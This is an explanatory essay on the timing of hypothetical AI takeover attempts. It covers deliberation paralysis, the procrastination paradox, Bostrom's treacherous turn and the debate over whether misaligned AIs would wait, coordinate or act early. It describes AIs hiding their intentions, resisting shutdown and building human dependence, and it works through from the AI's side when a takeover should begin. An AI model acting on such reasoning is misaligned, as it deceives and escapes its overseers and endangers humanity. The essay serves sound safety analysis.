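# Would a Superintelligent AI Overthink or Act? Deliberation, Waiting and Retries in AI Takeover Scenarios

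## The question and what it assumes

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an artificial intelligence ends human control over the world, whether by force, by deception or by making itself impossible to switch off. Most writing on the subject is about whether an AI could do this and whether it would have a reason to. A smaller body of work is about when an AI would decide to try, if it had the motive and some chance of success.

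Suppose a superintelligent AI has a plan for seizing control and thinks it is 90% likely to work. (The number is only an illustration.) The AI could carry out the plan today, keep looking for ways it could fail, or behave well for another five years while its position improves. Some people expect a very intelligent agent to keep thinking indefinitely, or to wait until the odds are something like 99.99%. Others expect it to act at 90%, and sometimes at much worse odds, because it could try again after a failure or because waiting is itself dangerous to it.

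### Terms

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. An AI is misaligned if its goals conflict with what its makers or humanity want. A takeover attempt ("attempt" for short) is an open or irreversible move by an AI to remove human control. An AI that quietly earns money and makes itself useful to generals is preparing, but has not yet made an attempt. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a broader definition in his essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. He counts an AI as trying to take over once it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will help bring about a takeover, so years of covert preparation would count. The narrower definition suits a question about timing because the AI cannot take back an open move.

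Decisive strategic advantage is a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means a lead "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", in the definition Carlsmith quotes in a later essay. Such a lead can be hard to recognise. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one commenter cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Others replied that the Spaniards relied heavily on disease, hostages and local rebels, so it was unclear whether they had a decisive advantage or won without one. An AI judging its own position would face the same difficulty without hindsight, so part of its 10% doubt might be about whether it has the advantage at all.

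### What the question takes for granted

The dispute only arises for an AI that already has a catastrophic goal. Whether anyone will build one is a separate matter, and Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, shows how much lies upstream of it. His argument for catastrophe by 2070 has six steps:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power would do for them.
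2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended and high-impact ways.
5. This grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe.

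Carlsmith estimated the probability of the whole chain at about 5% in 2021 and raised the figure to above 10% a year later. Whether an AI would act or wait concerns only the fourth and fifth steps. People who disagree sharply about how likely the third step is could still agree on what a misaligned superintelligence would do with a plan that had a 90% chance of success. The assumption of misalignment is worth taking seriously because, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), there is no widely agreed solution to aligning and controlling advanced AI, and leading experts regard the risk of takeover as substantial.

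The question assumes several things about the AI besides a bad goal. Carlsmith lists several conditions on the AI's mind. It must search over plans, act on the ones it picks, and stick to a plan long enough to finish it. Takeover must be among the plans it considers. It must also care about results in the world over a long enough period for power to be useful. An AI with ten minutes left to complete a coding task has no time to benefit from hacking into extra computers. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* adds that the AI chooses rationally and has a roughly accurate idea of its chances. These last two are strong assumptions. An AI that badly overrates itself might attack when its odds are too poor to justify it, and theories of rational choice would be a poor guide to when it would act.

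Even an AI that meets all these conditions may have no reason to attempt a takeover. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that disempowering humanity would have expected benefits for most final goals but also expected drawbacks, and if the drawbacks are larger, the AI should leave humanity alone.

### How an agent compares acting with not acting

Most writers on this question assume, at least roughly, an agent that maximises expected value. For each option, the agent considers the possible outcomes, scores each by how well it serves the agent's goal, weights the scores by probability, and adds them up. It then takes the option with the highest total, without separately checking whether it is sure enough to act.

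Carlsmith explains the comparison with the example of an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She thinks her chances of getting away with it are about even. Success would bring her roughly $10 million and a life on the run under another name. Her best honest option is to keep doing her job. Her choice depends on how much she likes that job, how much she wants the money if it means living on the run, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, and how much she fears the various ways of failing, some of which are fairly harmless, such as the hack not working and nobody noticing. We can't predict her choice from the odds alone, because she would stay if she loved the job and dreaded prison, but might take the same odds if she had debts and the company was about to fire her.

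The AI with the 90% plan is in the same position. A 10% risk of failure may be too high if humans already let it have nearly everything it wants and it would lose that by failing. But even a plan with a 10% chance of success may be well worth trying if humans intend to delete it tomorrow. We therefore can't infer from the AI's intelligence alone its break-even odds, the chance of success above which trying is worth more to it than not trying.

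Human intuitions about large gambles can mislead us about what an AI would do. In the same discussion of Bostrom's book, commenters argued over whether the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities while it alone had atomic bombs. One commenter, Larks, remarked that the US would probably have refused even a gamble with a 50% chance of global supremacy and a 50% chance of destruction. An AI with no aversion to risk and no moral rules against the act might accept it, if its goal gave it a use for the resources of the reachable universe. By its own standard, such an AI would be no more reckless than the American government, because it places an enormous value on winning and no extra penalty on uncertainty.

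An AI could also think longer or wait before acting. Either option helps only if it might change the AI's plan or improve its odds, and either is risky if the AI could lose its opportunity in the meantime. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models a case in which waiting has no benefit. An AI under human control faces a fixed chance of shutdown in every period. It can end that risk by confronting the humans, which always succeeds but carries a one-time penalty. Because the AI's prospects never improve, waiting only exposes it to more risk of shutdown, so Saklakov reduces the choice to confronting now or never. The dispute over patience concerns cases where an attempt can fail and the odds can change.

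Much of the older literature never reached that dispute because it assumed an AI that could take over almost at will. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* traces this assumption through the classic arguments, using the example of Bostrom's imaginary AI that is told to make at least one paperclip. The AI takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Such a small benefit could justify a takeover only if it required almost no effort or resources and almost never failed. The example also counts against the idea that wanting certainty keeps an AI passive, since this AI acts in order to become more certain.

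### Three meanings of paralysis

People who expect a superintelligence to overthink often use the phrase "analysis paralysis", which means failing to act because one never decides that one has deliberated enough. In arguments about AI, "paralysis" refers to at least three different situations.

One form of overthinking is computation that never finishes. A chess player in a timed game has a good move available but starts calculating the replies to it, then the replies to those, and loses when the clock runs out. Almost any legal move would have been better. The player delayed because they had no rule for when to stop, not because the position required it.

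Another way to overthink is to demand near-certainty before acting. Suppose someone looking for a flat finds one that suits her in every respect, but declines it because a better one might come up next week. She does the same the following month, while paying for a hotel. She decides quickly each time, but her standard of proof ignores what the delay costs her. High standards are sometimes justified by the possible outcomes, as when a skydiver refuses to jump with a parachute that is only 90% likely to open.

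The last is a reasoned choice to wait. A farmer with ripening wheat and a dry forecast leaves the crop standing for another week because he expects better grain and considers the risk of rain small. If the forecast changes, he harvests. The equivalent in an AI is strategic patience, which means delaying an attempt because the odds are improving and preparing in the meantime.

Unlike the farmer, the player and the flat-hunter do worse by their own goals than they could have done, so theirs are failures of decision. An observer who saw only that nothing had happened yet could not tell the three apart. The difference matters a great deal to people living alongside an AI, because one that can't stop calculating might stay harmless for good, while a patient one is harmless only until it has finished preparing.

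### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book, gives the best-known account of an AI that waits on purpose. Bostrom imagines decades in which automation gets safer as it gets smarter, with self-driving vehicles crashing less often and military robots hitting fewer bystanders. A research team then tests a promising general AI in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage, and finds that it behaves better as it becomes more intelligent. The team releases the AI because all the evidence so far supports doing so.

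Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, and does so more convincingly as it gets smarter, then strikes without warning or provocation once it is strong enough. *Superintelligence 8*, another post from the reading group, sets out the stages of his takeover scenario. First, researchers build an AI that can help to improve itself, and the AI gradually becomes the main force behind its own improvement. It then prepares covertly by making a long-term plan, pretending to be nice and, if necessary, escaping human control. Finally, it carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing the humans at the outset to remove opposition. The attempt, as defined above, begins only at this last stage.

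If Bostrom is right, a long record of good conduct is weak evidence of good goals, because a well-meaning AI and a patient hostile one would both produce it. He warns against reading the idea too narrowly. An AI that didn't care about its own survival could accept termination if it expected the programmers to replace it with a system that had a similar goal. It could even malfunction in a reassuring way so that the engineers would trust the next system more. Bostrom also describes an AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy, which gives helpful answers and earns money, without hiding anything, until it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. It has a reason to conceal this idea only if it thinks of it before it has a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom says it might then conceal the idea until nobody is able to resist, but he doesn't say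 how long it would wait or what it would risk by waiting.

### Four answers

Four positions on the AI with the 90% plan have emerged:

- It never finishes deliberating, because there is always something further to compute or to doubt.
- It waits until it is almost sure of success, because it has plenty of time and a failure would ruin everything.
- It acts on moderate or even poor odds, because it (or a successor with the same goal) can try again after a failure.
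- It acts early, because shutdown, retraining, replacement or a rival will take its chance away if it delays.

These positions come from scattered writings, many of them about something else, and no organised debate has compared them. proto.life's *5 ways to save humanity from a malicious ai* (2021) lists a defence based on endless deliberation, the researcher Alexey Turchin's "philosophical landmines", which are hard problems meant to halt an AI forever. In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that a functionally immortal AI could wait that long and use the time to make humanity dependent on it. Bostrom earlier described an AI that accepts its own termination, an idea related to the argument from repeated tries. Time pressure is central to Saklakov's equations and to a fictional scenario, AI Futures Project's *What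 Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). In an earlier scenario, a company discovered that its best model, Agent-4, was misaligned and shut it down. The 2026 story starts from the possibility that Agent-4 might not "go down without a fight".

Few of these writers reply to one another, and they often have different situations in mind. Yampolskiy pictures an AI that people trust and increasingly rely on, while AI Futures Project pictures one whose owner has just caught it misbehaving. Each prediction could be correct for its own case.

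## The view that it would never finish deliberating

Nobody seems to have argued in print that a superintelligence would deliberate forever and so never attempt anything. But work in economics, philosophy and mathematical logic describes several ways a very careful reasoner could fail to reach a decision. Casper (2020) comes closest to defending the view in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, arguing that even a superintelligence might have lasting flaws in how it makes decisions, including a tendency to procrastinate forever. However, Casper expects such flaws to cause failures only in unusual situations, often ones that an adversary has set up.

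The philosopher Dennett illustrates the basic worry in *Cognitive Wheels* with a story about three robots. The first has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. It pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers then build a robot that works out the side effects of its actions before it moves. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The third robot has a method for ignoring irrelevant side effects, but its bomb also goes off while it is still outside the room, adding to its list of thousands of side effects to ignore.

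The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Sperber and Wilson (1996) quote the line in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory* and consider the problem badly framed but worth addressing. Dennett didn't conclude that thinking machines must deliberate forever. People make midnight snacks without listing everything that won't happen as a result, so some way of thinking quickly must exist, and he wanted to know what it is. He also remarks that a creature that could solve any problem given a million years would not be intelligent. A superintelligence would presumably be better than people at ignoring irrelevant facts.

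That reply is fairly strong, but it relies on the definition of superintelligence. According to the more serious arguments for paralysis, careful reasoning itself causes the problem, so extra intelligence wouldn't help.

### Deciding how long to think

Free information can help a decision-maker and never leaves them worse off. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* discusses this result as Good's Principle, after the mathematician I. J. Good. Something similar seems to hold for thinking. If another hour of planning has no downside and might improve the decision, an agent should take the hour, and then the next one. The argument for paralysis would be close to correct if thinking had no downside.

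Deliberation takes time and resources, and the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out in 1967 that the standard theory of rational choice has trouble accounting for this. He imagined someone betting on a remote digit of pi. The digit follows from things she already knows, so the theory requires her to compute it before she bets, even if the computation costs more than she could win. The obvious fix is to include the time and resources spent thinking in the theory, but Savage wondered whether that would lead to a paradox.

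The economist John Conlisk described the paradox in 1996, in a passage that the philosopher Weatherson examines in *Ties* (2024). An agent starts with a decision, P. Once we include the effort of thinking, the agent faces a larger problem, F(P), in which it also has to choose how to think about P. Solving F(P) takes effort too, so the agent faces F(F(P)), and so on without end. The psychologist Gary Klein made the same complaint in "The Fiction of Optimization" (2001), arguing that working out how much effort to spend on optimising itself takes effort.

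For the AI with the 90% plan, P is whether to launch the plan now. F(P) includes the option of running another thousand simulations first. F(F(P)) includes the option of first studying whether simulations are a better use of time than, say, reading the generals' email. Conlisk's answer was roughly that these questions soon become too silly to matter. Weatherson isn't satisfied with that, because F(F(P)) may be harder than P, and an agent that stops there seems to have stopped at an arbitrary place.

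The physicist Edward Fredkin pointed out that the more evenly matched two options are, the harder it is to choose between them, and the less the choice matters. So an agent that thinks until it knows which option is better will spend the most time on its least important decisions. If the AI compares its plans by simulating them, it needs on the order of a hundred runs of each to tell a plan that works 90% of the time from one that works 80% of the time. To tell 90% from 90.01%, it needs tens of millions of runs of each, and choosing the better plan gains it only one extra success in ten thousand attempts.

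The regress shows that an agent can't justify every piece of thinking by earlier thinking, but it doesn't follow that the agent can't act. Weatherson answers that a rational agent needs to follow a good procedure for F(P), but doesn't need to work out that it is good. His example is a shopper who takes the nearest undamaged can of chickpeas. One of the cans on the shelf is very slightly better than the rest, but finding out which would take more effort than the difference is worth. The shopper's habit ends the search, even if he has never studied the habit. Weatherson adds that any finite creature that follows rules must follow some of them without consulting a further rule.

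An AI could get such a habit from its designers or from training. Good called the relevant standard "Type II rationality", which means maximising expected utility after accounting for the time and other resources that deliberation uses. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this idea into a rule for machines. For each possible computation, the machine estimates how much it would improve the final decision, then subtracts the expected loss from delay and from using other resources. It carries out the computation with the highest net value, and acts once none has a positive net value. This also resolves Fredkin's puzzle, because a computation that could only reveal a tiny difference between two plans has very little value, so the machine can pick either plan.

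Estimating the value of a computation takes more computation, so the regress comes back, but in a form that engineers can manage. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, studied how much effort a system should devote to metareasoning, which is reasoning about how to reason. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, say that finding the perfect sequence of computations is intractable, so they built an algorithm that learns to approximate it. The algorithm came close to the best possible performance in tests of deciding when to stop computing, dividing computation between competing options, and planning. In a simulated emergency, it was still useful after they counted the time it spent on metareasoning.

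The best-known alternative is the economist Herbert Simon's "satisficing", in which an agent sets a standard and takes the first option that meets it. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, describes someone booking a conference hotel who wants a room under $150, within five miles, with at least three stars and breakfast. She checks hotels one at a time and books the first that qualifies. The social theorist Jon Elster thought satisficing could end the regress, because an agent could decide at some level that it had deliberated enough.

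Thorstad doubts that satisficing helps. The hotel guest still has to choose her standards, the order in which she looks at hotels and when to lower her demands, and she could deliberate about each of these. I. J. Good's standard has the same limitation if we read it as requiring the agent to prove, before acting, that it has met the standard. In both cases the regress ends because the agent runs some routine without first deliberating about whether to run it. This matters much more than whether the routine is satisficing or something more elaborate.

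Thorstad proposes separately judging an action, the deliberation behind it and the choice of how to deliberate. An agent may choose a sensible way to deliberate and still take the wrong action. If that is right, the time and computation that thinking requires give us a reason to expect a superintelligence to make some mistakes about timing. It might attack a month too early because it ran a quick check when a more thorough one would have found a flaw. Present language models sometimes think for too long, but this happens because their stopping rule is badly set, and training can change it.

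### The button that nobody presses

A different argument for paralysis involves an agent that trusts its own future too much. Imagine an endless row of agents, one for each moment in time. They could be successive versions of one AI, each of which writes the next. There is a button, and each agent gets a payoff of 1 if it or any later agent presses the button, and 0 if none of them does. When this happens makes no difference to the payoff. Every agent follows the same rule, which is to press the button unless it can prove that a later agent will press it. Every agent also trusts the proofs of the next. The reasoning then goes as follows:

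1. Agent 1 considers leaving the button alone.
2. It knows that agent 2 follows the same rule. So agent 2 will either press the button or hold back because it has proved that a still later agent will press it.
3. Agent 1 trusts agent 2's proofs, so it concludes that somebody after agent 1 presses the button in either case.
4. Agent 1 has now proved that a later agent will press the button, so it follows the rule and does nothing.
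5. Agent 2 reasons in the same way about agent 3, agent 3 about agent 4, and so on. Nobody ever presses the button.

Every agent in the row is wrongly certain that the button will be pressed. Each step is reasonable on its own, but agent 1 relies on agent 2, which relies on agent 3, and so on, so every agent's press depends on another agent's reasoning.

This is the procrastination paradox. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky 2013), a note from a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, connects it with a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. The theorem concerns an infinite series of formal theories that all include ordinary arithmetic, where each theory proves that the next one is sound, meaning that it proves only true things. Such theories can have only "nonstandard models", which means roughly that they can be true only of number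 systems that contain extra "numbers" after all the ordinary ones. In a system like that, it can be true that somebody presses the button at some step even though nobody presses it at any step that an agent could reach.

The puzzle is part of the serious problem of how an AI could trust its successors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes two ways to go wrong. Agents that trust their future selves because they trust the results of their own reasoning run into a contradiction, known as the Löbian obstacle. Those that trust their future selves without a reason tend to avoid the contradiction but put tasks off forever because they can always do them later. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) connects these difficulties to any AI that tries to verify a more capable successor or safely delegate to one.

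However, only a very odd AI would delay a takeover attempt for this reason. The paradox needs an infinite row of agents. In a row of a hundred, agent 100 can't prove that anyone after it will press the button, so it presses. The other ninety-nine can prove that agent 100 will press it, so they wait. An AI with a deadline would therefore act at the last moment rather than never, and its delay wouldn't mean that the people living alongside it were safe.

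The agents also have to be indifferent to timing. If the payoff loses 1% of its value with every step, agent 1 can get 1 by pressing now or at most 0.99 by leaving it to a later agent, so an agent that maximises its payoff presses at once. This reply has less force for an AI whose goal concerns the resources of the whole reachable universe, which might hardly care whether it wins this year or next. But such an AI would still have to consider whether its successors will get the chance, because real planners don't have proofs about what later versions of themselves will do. If there is some probability that humans will shut down agent 2 or give it different goals, leaving the button to agent 2 lowers agent 1's expected payoff, even if agent 1 has unlimited patience.

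Casper describes versions of the paradox in which the payoff keeps growing. Suppose an agent has a reservoir of utility that doubles at every step, and must give up a fixed amount of utility to maintain it. Waiting one more step before using the reservoir is always better. An agent that assumes it has infinitely many steps will therefore never use the reservoir and will give up utility to maintain it forever. Discounting the future doesn't prevent this if the reservoir grows faster than the discount shrinks it. Casper points out that temporal-difference learning, a common training method, could produce agents that behave this way. It trains an agent to value its current situation as the immediate reward plus a discounted estimate of the next situation's value, so the agent may keep pursuing rewards it never receives.

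A takeover plan gives an AI less reason to wait forever, because the plan's chance of success can't exceed 100% and so can't keep doubling. If that chance is the only thing that improves with waiting, any constant discount on later rewards will eventually outweigh the gain from waiting another step.

Another of Casper's cases involves an agent that refuses the better action even though nothing in the problem is infinite. The agent must cross a river by swimming or by taking a bridge, which is the better option. A troll that can read the agent's mind will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses it without believing that crossing is worthwhile. Under certain assumptions about how the agent reasons about hypothetical actions, it can prove that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, so it swims. This happens even if the agent initially put the chance of an explosion at one in ten thousand and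 the harm would be tiny. An agent with a different theory of hypothetical actions could cross the bridge, and few takeover plans involve an opponent that can read the AI's mind.

Turchin proposes that humans build such traps on purpose, as "philosophical landmines". Casper is interested in using decision-theoretic flaws to contain an AI, but gives several reasons why it would be hard. An agent can use its decision theory to decide whether to keep that theory, and if the theory is at all useful, the agent will recognise some of the theory's mistakes. So the AI might build a successor without the flaw. A powerful agent might also ignore the rules of the game that its captors had designed. And if humans could control the AI by letting it chase an imaginary reward, they could probably do so more simply by giving it a real one.

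### Endless checking

The remaining argument concerns an agent that never becomes certain. "The Superintelligent Will" gives a more detailed version of Bostrom's one-paperclip example, in which an AI's goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, the AI checks that there really are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Each further batch of tests is worth less than the last, but the AI keeps testing as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. More intelligence wouldn't stop the testing. As one commenter noted under *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a forum post about the passage, a reasoner who starts out less than fully certain and updates probabilities correctly can't reach full certainty from any finite amount of evidence. We can easily imagine an AI treating its takeover plan the same way and always finding one more thing to test.

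A natural fix is to let the AI stop deliberating when it is, say, 99% sure. *A Little Puzzle about Termination* raises the objection that the AI could never be certain that it was 99% sure, so it would have to check that too. The post answers that the AI only needs to be 99% sure and doesn't need to know that it is. Similarly, a thermostat turns the heating off when its sensor reaches 20 degrees, without first checking that the sensor has done so. Like Weatherson's shopper, the AI stops because it is in a particular state, and it doesn't need a theory about that state.

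Several commenters thought that a threshold would be fragile in an AI that can rewrite itself. While the AI is still below 99%, the best way to get there may be to turn itself into something that simply maximises the probability, and the new version might have no reason to keep the threshold. Others suggested a more robust solution: penalise the use of resources, so that the AI stops checking when the penalty for another test outweighs the test's value. Bostrom's example already allows for this, since his AI checks forever only if doing so has no relevant downside.

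Endless checking wouldn't make an AI harmless, because every further test takes resources. Bostrom uses the term "infrastructure profusion" for cases where an AI redirects most resources to infrastructure at humanity's expense. One example in *Superintelligence 12* is an AI whose goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous question about prime numbers. The task requires only thinking, but the AI causes a catastrophe by turning resources into hardware to think with.

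An AI that doubts whether its plan will work therefore has a reason to delay, but one that doubts whether it has achieved its goal may have a reason to seize the means of finding out. The paperclip case depends on a takeover that has almost no downside for the AI, but a milder version applies more widely. An AI that wants to think for a thousand years needs electricity and computers for that long, and needs to know that nobody will switch it off. Attempting the takeover it is deliberating about might be the surest way to get these things.

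### How a small risk of waiting ends the deliberation

A simple example with illustrative numbers shows how much the case for paralysis depends on the assumption that thinking longer has no downside. Suppose an AI can plan for as many rounds as it likes. After n rounds, its plan has an n/(n+1) chance of working, which is 1/2 after one round, 2/3 after two and 9/10 after nine. The AI has only one attempt and values only success.

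The first case is an AI that can plan in complete safety. After n rounds of planning, one more raises its chance of success from n/(n+1) to (n+1)/(n+2), which is always an improvement. After 99 rounds the improvement is only about a hundredth of a percentage point, but the AI loses nothing by taking another round. If it keeps planning whenever another round would help, it never acts and so gets nothing.

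Even in this case, an AI that never acts is making a mistake. There is no best moment to act, because waiting one more round would always have been better, but never acting is the worst policy. An AI that compared whole policies would notice this, and could resolve to act after 9,999 rounds with a 99.99% chance of success.

Now add a hazard of waiting. In each round there is a chance h that the AI loses its opportunity, perhaps because humans shut it down. If it plans for another round, it survives with probability 1 − h and can then act on better odds. This is worth doing if

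(1 − h) × (n+1)/(n+2) > n/(n+1).

Multiplying both sides by (n+1)(n+2) gives (1 − h)(n+1)² > n(n+2). The right-hand side equals (n+1)² − 1, so the condition reduces to h(n+1)² < 1. The AI therefore keeps planning until (n+1)² reaches 1/h, then acts. (At exactly 1/h, it is indifferent between acting and planning for one more round.) Its odds are then about 1 minus the square root of h. It only needs to look one round ahead, because once another round isn't worth the risk, later rounds are worth it even less.

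| Hazard per round | Rounds of planning | Odds when it acts | Overall chance of success, including the risk of losing the opportunity first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 1% | 9 | 90% | 82% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 99% | 98% |

With a hazard of 1% per round, the AI with the 90% plan is therefore right to act by its own standard. If it insisted on 99%, it would need 99 rounds and would have only a 37% chance of still having its opportunity at the end, so its overall chance of success would fall from 82% to 37%. Even a small hazard is enough to end the deliberation, but it still allows a lot of caution. Because of the square root, if the hazard falls to a hundredth of what it was, the AI accepts a tenth of the risk of failure it accepted before.

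The calculation doesn't depend on shutdown, since an AI in no danger would behave the same way if success lost 1% of its value with each round of delay. The shape of the learning curve matters more. Suppose each round of planning halves the remaining chance of failure, so the odds of success run 50%, 75%, 87.5% and so on. With a 1% hazard per round, the AI acts after six rounds, at odds of about 98%. It acts sooner than in the original example and is more likely to succeed, because it learns faster.

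The length of a round also matters, because a fast thinker can do a lot of planning in a period when little is likely to happen to it. Suppose a round takes one hour and the AI has a 1% chance per year of losing its opportunity. (There are reasons to think the true hazard could be much higher.) The hazard per round is then a little over one in a million. Under the original learning curve, the AI plans for about 936 hours, or 39 days, and then acts with a 99.9% chance of success. Although the wait is short, the AI would look to an observer like an agent that insists on near-certainty.

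## The view that it would wait until almost certain of success

Several writers expect a misaligned superintelligence to wait much longer than 39 days before acting, because they think the world will change in its favour in the meantime. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) follows the logic of Bostrom's treacherous turn in predicting that such an AI would appear aligned until humans could no longer intervene effectively. An AI that waited for that point wouldn't launch a plan with a 90% chance of success if humans could still stop it in the other 10% of cases.

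### Waiting for decades

Yampolskiy suggests the longest delay, of years or even decades. He accepts that a quick takeover is plausible, but thinks that people who focus on one overlook how much a long-lived agent could gain from time. His argument has roughly five premises:

1. The AI doesn't age and may experience time differently from humans, so decades might hardly matter to it if its goals are long-term.
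2. Patience goes with intelligence. Evolutionary biologists and behavioural economists often treat the ability to defer gratification as a sign of strategic skill, so an advanced AI could well favour restraint.
3. The AI can gain leverage with little suspicion and little risk by working inside power grids, telecommunications, finance, healthcare and supply chains.
4. People will hand over control of essential systems willingly, because relying on AI makes life more convenient and prosperous.
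5. After decades of this, people will have lost most of their ability to resist, and the AI will have a decisive advantage.

The argument also assumes that people will not become more watchful. Yampolskiy's AI builds trust over time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how vigilance might fade even without manipulation, because governments and the public could become complacent if companies appear to have aligned their AI.

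The first two premises give the argument little support. An AI that doesn't age is able to wait, but this gives it no reason to, and humans can still delete it. A patient AI could also act today, just as a patient investor sells a share that she expects to stop rising. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, that waiting is both useful to the AI and nearly safe.

The chance of success the AI should wait for depends on how fast its position improves. Suppose the AI with the 90% plan can halve its remaining chance of failure with each year of quiet work, and the hazard of waiting is 1% per year. (These numbers, like those in this section's other examples, are only illustrations.) As with the earlier rounds of planning, it should stop waiting once another year would add more risk than it removes. In this example, it should stop after three years, when its plan has just under a 99%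 chance of success.

To reach 99.99%, the same AI would have to wait ten years, and waiting that long would make sense only if the hazard were below about one in ten thousand per year. If each halving took five years instead of one, the wait would be fifty years, and the hazard would have to be below about one in fifty thousand per year. It's hard to see how an AI could face so little risk while humans still control the computers it runs on.

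Yampolskiy's scenario does offer a possible answer, because people who depend on an AI will find it harder to switch off. Suppose the yearly risk of losing the opportunity starts at 1% but also halves every year. Then it is always worth waiting another year, and the total risk is only about 2% however long the AI waits. So an AI whose position becomes safer over time could reasonably wait for decades. By then, though, humans might have so little power left that the AI would barely need to attempt an open takeover.

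### Why the first attempt might succeed

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger also expects a deceptive AI to wait, but he bases this on how companies are likely to build AI. Training an advanced AI takes far more computing power than running it, so he expects most organisations to use copies of the first one or imitate it closely. If that AI is deceptive and nobody notices during training, nearly all the AIs in use will be deceptive in much the same way. They could coordinate, wait for the best moment and then all turn on humans at the same time. An AI that expects to be replaced might otherwise have to act early despite poor odds, but Hubinger thinks it has less reason to do so if its replacement would probably have similar goals.

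A critic objected that this story requires a sudden jump from AIs that can barely deceive anyone to AIs that can coordinate a takeover. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher, restated Hubinger's argument without the jump. He distinguished three skills: taking over the world, deceiving people, and knowing whether one can currently take over. In his scenario, all three improve gradually, but AIs become good at deception and at judging their own chances first. They will then recognise that their chances are poor and can hide their intentions until those chances improve, so the first attempt should succeed.

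Kokotajlo compared this to a mutiny. Sailors who want to seize a ship keep quiet until morale is low enough and the captain unpopular enough for them to win. The captain sees no failed mutiny first, even though nothing about the crew changed suddenly.

The critic asked why the same reasoning wouldn't show that no human ever deceives another before being able to take over the world, when people do lie and steal for smaller gains and AIs might too. Kokotajlo replied that an AI that tricked a chief executive out of a company's money would probably lose the money or be shut down once the executive found out, so an AI with larger ambitions would have a reason to pass up small crimes. He accepted that such crimes were likely if AI developed slowly and many different systems existed, but he thought that improbable.

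The two were closer on takeover attempts than on lesser incidents. The critic agreed that we might never see an AI try and fail to take over the world before one succeeds, and put the chance of a failed attempt at only 20%. But he gave 90% to AI misconduct on the scale of embezzlement, and 60% to harm serious enough to be huge news. These estimates assume that AI abilities grow without jumps and that nobody has solved the problem by the time AIs can do such things. Such incidents would be warning shots, meaning visible, non-final failures or harms that alert people to the danger from an AI. Hubinger's argument is therefore a stronger reason to expect no failed takeovers than to expect no warning at all.

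His assumption that the AIs would cooperate is also open to doubt. The critic pointed out that humans are built much alike and still fail to coordinate, and that even two identical systems could conflict if each wanted something for itself. Similar training methods might also produce different misaligned goals. An AI surrounded by others with different goals could not count on them to wait, or on its replacement to finish what it started.

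It is an empirical question whether AIs will learn to judge their own chances before they can take over, and the evidence from language models does not much favour the patience view. Barkan and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether models could predict their own success on tasks. All the models were overconfident, although most did better than chance at telling the tasks they would complete from the ones they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except among Anthropic's Claude models. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks.

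A superintelligence might well do better, since it could notice that it had overrated itself a few times and lower its estimates. But such correction works best when mistakes are frequent, minor and easy to recognise. An AI could learn from thousands of programming tasks how often its code fails and still have little idea how an army would respond to an AI coup.

### The narrow range between harmless and unstoppable

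In *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* (2020), Kokotajlo gave another reason to doubt that we would see a frightening failure first. An AI that caused one would have to be clever enough to do alarming damage but not clever enough to win. He thought the range of ability between the two was very narrow, and that an AI inside it would probably realise this and wait. His example of such a failure was an AI about as clever as a very clever politician, which escapes and takes over North Korea before anyone stops it.

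The range could be wider than it looks if an AI's abilities are uneven. For instance, an AI might be brilliant at breaking into computers but poor at predicting people, so it could do a great deal of damage but not hold on to power. If progress is slow, it might stay in that state for years. The claim that the AI would wait then matters more than the claim that the range is narrow, and whether it would wait depends, again, on the AI judging itself accurately.

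Kokotajlo also set a high bar for a warning shot, counting only events that would change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who had dismissed existential risk from AI. One respondent said COVID-19 would probably fail the equivalent test for pandemics. Kokotajlo expected many smaller alarms, such as AI employees embezzling funds, AI assistants threatening their users and AI soldiers deserting. He accepted that a series of minor events could persuade as many people as one dramatic event, and was more likely to happen. He also gave about a 5% chance that, contrary to his general view, an AI in the narrow range would make an attempt with roughly a 1% chance of success because it had little to gain from waiting.

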